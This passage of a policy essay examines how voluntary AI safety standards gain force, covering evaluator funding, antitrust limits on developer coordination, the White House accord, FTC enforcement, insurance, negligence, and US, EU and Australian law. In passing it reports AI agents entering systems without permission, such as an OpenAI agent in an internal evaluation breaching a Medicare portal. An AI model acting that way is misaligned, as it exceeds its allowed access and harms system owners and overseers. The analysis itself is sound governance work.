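In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former officials and policy experts, propose ways to make such a body more trustworthy. They compare developers who fund their own evaluators to the banks and other issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed. An evaluator that depends on a developer's money might likewise hesitate to fail that developer's model.

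FINRA's board has more public governors than industry ones, but Nguyen and colleagues don't think board seats alone solve the problem, since the interests of the public members can shift too. They would instead divide the work so that only funders outside the industry pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Companies could fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, and institutions that serve the public interest would carry out the evaluations. For instance, the research organisation RAND could contribute security expertise while the Center for Democracy & Technology covered civil rights.

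They also want developers to commit money and access together for several years, including access to models used only internally. At present, a developer can decide release by release what outsiders may examine. Access to internal models matters for agents because several of the incidents of 2026 happened before release, so an evaluator that saw only finished products would have missed them.

Under one proposal, a standards body would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model on one day, and would admit openly that early results are provisional. It would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. Some results would be secret because a test might reveal a new way to attack computers, so under the proposal there should be rules from the start on what the public, the developer and cleared officials can each see.

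These suggestions are sensible, but Nguyen and colleagues don't identify who would provide the neutral funding, and government budgets can be as unreliable as company donations. Their design would also do more to make the body's findings credible than to make a developer act on them. A trustworthy report that a model is dangerous would still need the backing of a law, a customer or an insurer.

### Would the largest developers shut out their rivals?

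Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies writing them. Li reports a similar fear among people in the industry that SAFA could become a barrier, particularly for open-source developers.

The fear is reasonable because a fixed cost hurts a small company more. If one evaluation costs $5 million (an invented figure), a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, and one with $100 million spends 5%. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models would help start-ups, but not a small developer that has just reached the frontier. Whoever chooses the benchmarks for that exemption also decides which rivals have to pay for evaluations.

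The established developers have commercial reasons to want such barriers. In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many of the developers' safety concerns are genuine, but points out that they have little protection against cheaper competitors. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that in September, models anyone can download were only about four months behind the leading American ones. Gomez also has commercial interests, since Cohere competes with these companies.

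American law already offers some protection against companies that use standards to shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical pipe packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel pipe makers had no immunity from antitrust law. But a lawsuit that takes eight years would not help an AI start-up much. SAFA could reduce this risk more cheaply by publishing its drafts, letting outsiders vote on thresholds, and subsidising tests for small developers.

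### Do the companies need an antitrust waiver?

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint technical standard against any harm to competition, but they treat agreements to fix prices or limit output much more severely. Three developers that agree on a format for incident reports probably face a fairly low legal risk. Agreeing to delay their next models by six months would be riskier, because it would limit what customers can buy.

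A safety motive might not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, even though the society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

Developers have complained for some time that they don't know which kinds of cooperation antitrust law allows. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a request from Anthropic for official guidance and, like a Lawfare article, describes fear of antitrust scrutiny as an obstacle to cooperation on safety. In September 2026 Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" so that developers could coordinate a slower pace.

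OpenAI's Chris Lehane disagreed, saying that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Several antitrust experts pointed out that the authorities had already declared sharing cybersecurity information lawful. Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because talking about safety is different from agreeing to slow down.

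Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was hostile to the request. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations could keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that a month earlier he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious", so he presumably thought there was competition worth protecting.

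The size of the exemption request is disputed. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse and argues that safety talks can go ahead under a different structure.

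Clearer antitrust guidance would probably be enough for standards work. The FTC and the Justice Department opened an inquiry in February 2026 into replacing their 2000 guidance on collaboration among competitors, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, asked the agencies to give companies more certainty about standards and safety testing. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said his team had daily discussions about the limits of information-sharing. But guidance can't make every agreement lawful, and a collective slowdown would be legally safer for the companies if Congress or a regulator ordered it.

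### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It doesn't bind companies that rent agents from the signatories.

The promises became more specific on 3 December, when administration officials met the companies. Each company agreed that by the end of 2026 it would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for its internal controls. These controls are meant partly to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials meet with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum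 standards for the controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. The companies choose their auditors and set their own internal standards, so a company could satisfy the accord with a standard its agents already meet. A common standard for the audits, which SAFA might one day supply, would make the results easier to compare.

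Companies also keep making voluntary promises. In November, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security. They promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta didn't sign, and it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the pledge, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

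### Could the FTC punish a broken promise?

The FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers about safety, even if the standard involved is voluntary, under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the agency has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions.

Privacy Shield, a scheme for transferring personal data from Europe, is a good precedent. American companies could choose whether to join, but the FTC could pursue any that falsely claimed to take part, and it did this many times.

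The same reasoning could apply to the White House accord. The FTC would have a fairly strong case if a developer told customers in February 2027 that an external auditor monitors its models, but had never hired one. The case would be much weaker if the developer missed the deadline and admitted it, because breaking a promise isn't always deception. It would be weaker still if the developer had said only that it "will aim to" meet the commitment. The agency would also have to show that a promise made at the White House influenced customers.

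Ferguson has said that the FTC's work on AI concentrates on marketing claims that products don't live up to. The agency's July 2026 draft policy covers both explicit and implied promises, but focuses mainly on hidden political bias in chatbots, according to Mint's *'Everyone should be deeply suspicious'* (2026). So the legal tool exists, but the current FTC may not use it for agent safety. The agency also usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It typically obtains an order, then seeks fines if the company violates it.

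Section 5 applies to most businesses that use agents as well as to developers. A shop that advertises an agent that "always asks before it buys" could be violating it if the agent buys without asking. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer or vaguer ones.

### Other ways a voluntary standard gains force

Several other pressures can turn optional guidance into something a company has to follow. They differ a great deal in whom they reach.

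| Source of pressure | Who must comply | From when | Does it cover companies that only use agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing contract** | The companies that sign it | The date in the contract | Yes, if they sign |
| **Insurance** | Policyholders | The start of the policy | Yes |
| **Negligence law** | Anyone who owes others a duty of care | Already | Yes |
| **California's disclosure law** | Mainly large frontier developers | January 2026 | No |
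| **New York's RAISE Act** | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | No |
| **Illinois's audit law** | Frontier developers | Audits begin in 2028 | No |
| **EU rules for high-risk AI** | Providers, with lighter duties for users | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk uses |
| **Australia's planned rules** | Frontier developers | Not yet in force | Probably not directly |

#### Purchasing contracts

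A customer can make a voluntary standard binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract. For example, Visa, Mastercard and other card companies wrote a private security standard called PCI DSS, and shops have to follow it under their contracts with the banks that process their payments. A shop that refuses can lose the ability to take cards.

A contract clause works best if it requires something a court could check, such as "The supplier will report any unauthorised action in our accounts within 72 hours." "The supplier follows the OWASP list" is much weaker, because a list of risks doesn't set requirements. The 80-person wholesaler from the earlier example probably couldn't negotiate a reporting clause with a large supplier, but a bank might, and the supplier may then offer the same terms to all its customers.

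Contracts can also pass duties from developers to their customers. In *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new state laws, Tam (2026) advises companies to restrict what AI systems may do, have a way to suspend them, and review contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. A company that only rents an agent could therefore have to report incidents under the developer's terms, although no statute requires it to.

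#### Insurance

An insurer can refuse cover, charge more or exclude certain losses if a company lacks particular controls. AIUC, for example, sells insurance based on its own standard for agents, and the nuclear operators' insurer takes INPO's evaluations into account. Insurance can influence ordinary companies that no AI law covers, and it can do so before anything goes wrong.

A false answer on a company's insurance application can also put its cover at risk. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a customer's cyber policy, alleging that the customer had falsely claimed to protect its logins with a second security check. The parties soon agreed to cancel the policy. If the wholesaler stated that a person approves every new payee, but the payment system didn't enforce this, the wholesaler might have no cover when it needed to make a claim.

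Insurers need data to set sensible prices, and they have little data on agents. An insurer that can't estimate a risk may exclude it instead of rewarding good controls. Incident reports in a common format would help. Policies also cap payouts, so an insurer with $10 million at stake has little reason to care whether a disaster costs $100 million or $1 billion.

#### Negligence

A company that carelessly harms others may have to compensate them. In the United States, an influential test for negligence, set out by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $500,000 of harm, and a control would prevent all of it. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, so by this test a company would be negligent if it left out a control costing $6,000 a year, but not one costing $15,000.

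A published standard can influence a negligence case because it shows that people knew about the risk and had a practical way to reduce it. But a court can demand more than the industry usually does. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand's court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs had them at the time. Following the October 2026 practices for agents would therefore help a company's defence without guaranteeing its success.

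Making companies pay for harm to outsiders is the best available way to address it. In the previous section's example, a company lost $700,000 a year by adopting a control that spared outsiders $2.7 million of harm. The control would be worth its cost if the company expected to pay for at least 26% of that harm.

Courts may not reach even that share. Victims have to discover which agent harmed them, and Services Australia might never have known about the breach of its Medicare portal if OpenAI hadn't emailed. Victims must also show that the missing control would have prevented the harm. In many American states, someone who loses money but suffers no injury or property damage often can't recover the loss by suing for negligence.

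Companies that use agents can't assume that the developer will bear the blame. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the chatbot on its website gave the customer wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

#### State disclosure and audit laws

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models with annual revenue of more than $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer takes account of national and international standards and of best practices that the industry agrees on. If a developer writes a voluntary standard into its framework, that standard becomes binding on it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

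The fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group, so the publicity may hurt more. The law also gives developers a reason to publish vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the definition is narrow. It includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it may not have qualified. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

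Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam. Auditors need something to measure a company against, so this law should increase demand for precise standards. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that California will soon start designating and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks, which could stop developers from hiring the most lenient auditor.

None of these laws covers a company just because it uses an agent. Connecticut's law, which protects whistleblowers and requires internal channels for reporting risks, is also aimed at developers. A federal law could replace some of the state rules. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden state requirements on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, though the company has promised to rewrite parts of it after criticism. By late November, Congress had several proposals for mandatory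 audits and incident reports but had passed none of them.

#### The European presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act gives companies a legal advantage for following a voluntary standard. For example, an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk under the Act, so its supplier must meet requirements such as human oversight and record-keeping. If the supplier follows a harmonised standard, it is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

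Suppliers may still ignore the standard, but most will probably find it cheaper to follow it than to defend an alternative, particularly when fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. Delays to the European standards also leave companies without this protection for longer.

Employers that use the screening agent must also follow the supplier's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the agent, and keep its logs for at least six months. The wholesaler's invoice agent would normally fall outside the high-risk rules, because paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. But if the wholesaler used the same model to rank job applicants, it would have to comply with those rules from 2 December 2027.

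#### Australia's planned rules

In November 2026, two months after it disclosed the Medicare breach, the Australian government announced a plan for mandatory safety and security rules for frontier AI. Making a standard compulsory is the most direct way to get companies to follow it, but the plan itself isn't binding. Because the rules target frontier AI, Australian businesses that rent agents would probably notice them mainly through their suppliers' contracts.

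A rule that applied only to products on sale in Australia would not have covered the Medicare case, because OpenAI's agent was taking part in an internal evaluation, not serving an Australian customer. The government could require any developer that sells in Australia to control its internal tests too, and to notify the owners of Australian systems promptly when an agent enters them without permission. Exclusion from the Australian market would hurt a large developer more than a public reprimand would, although the market is small enough that some developers might consider leaving.
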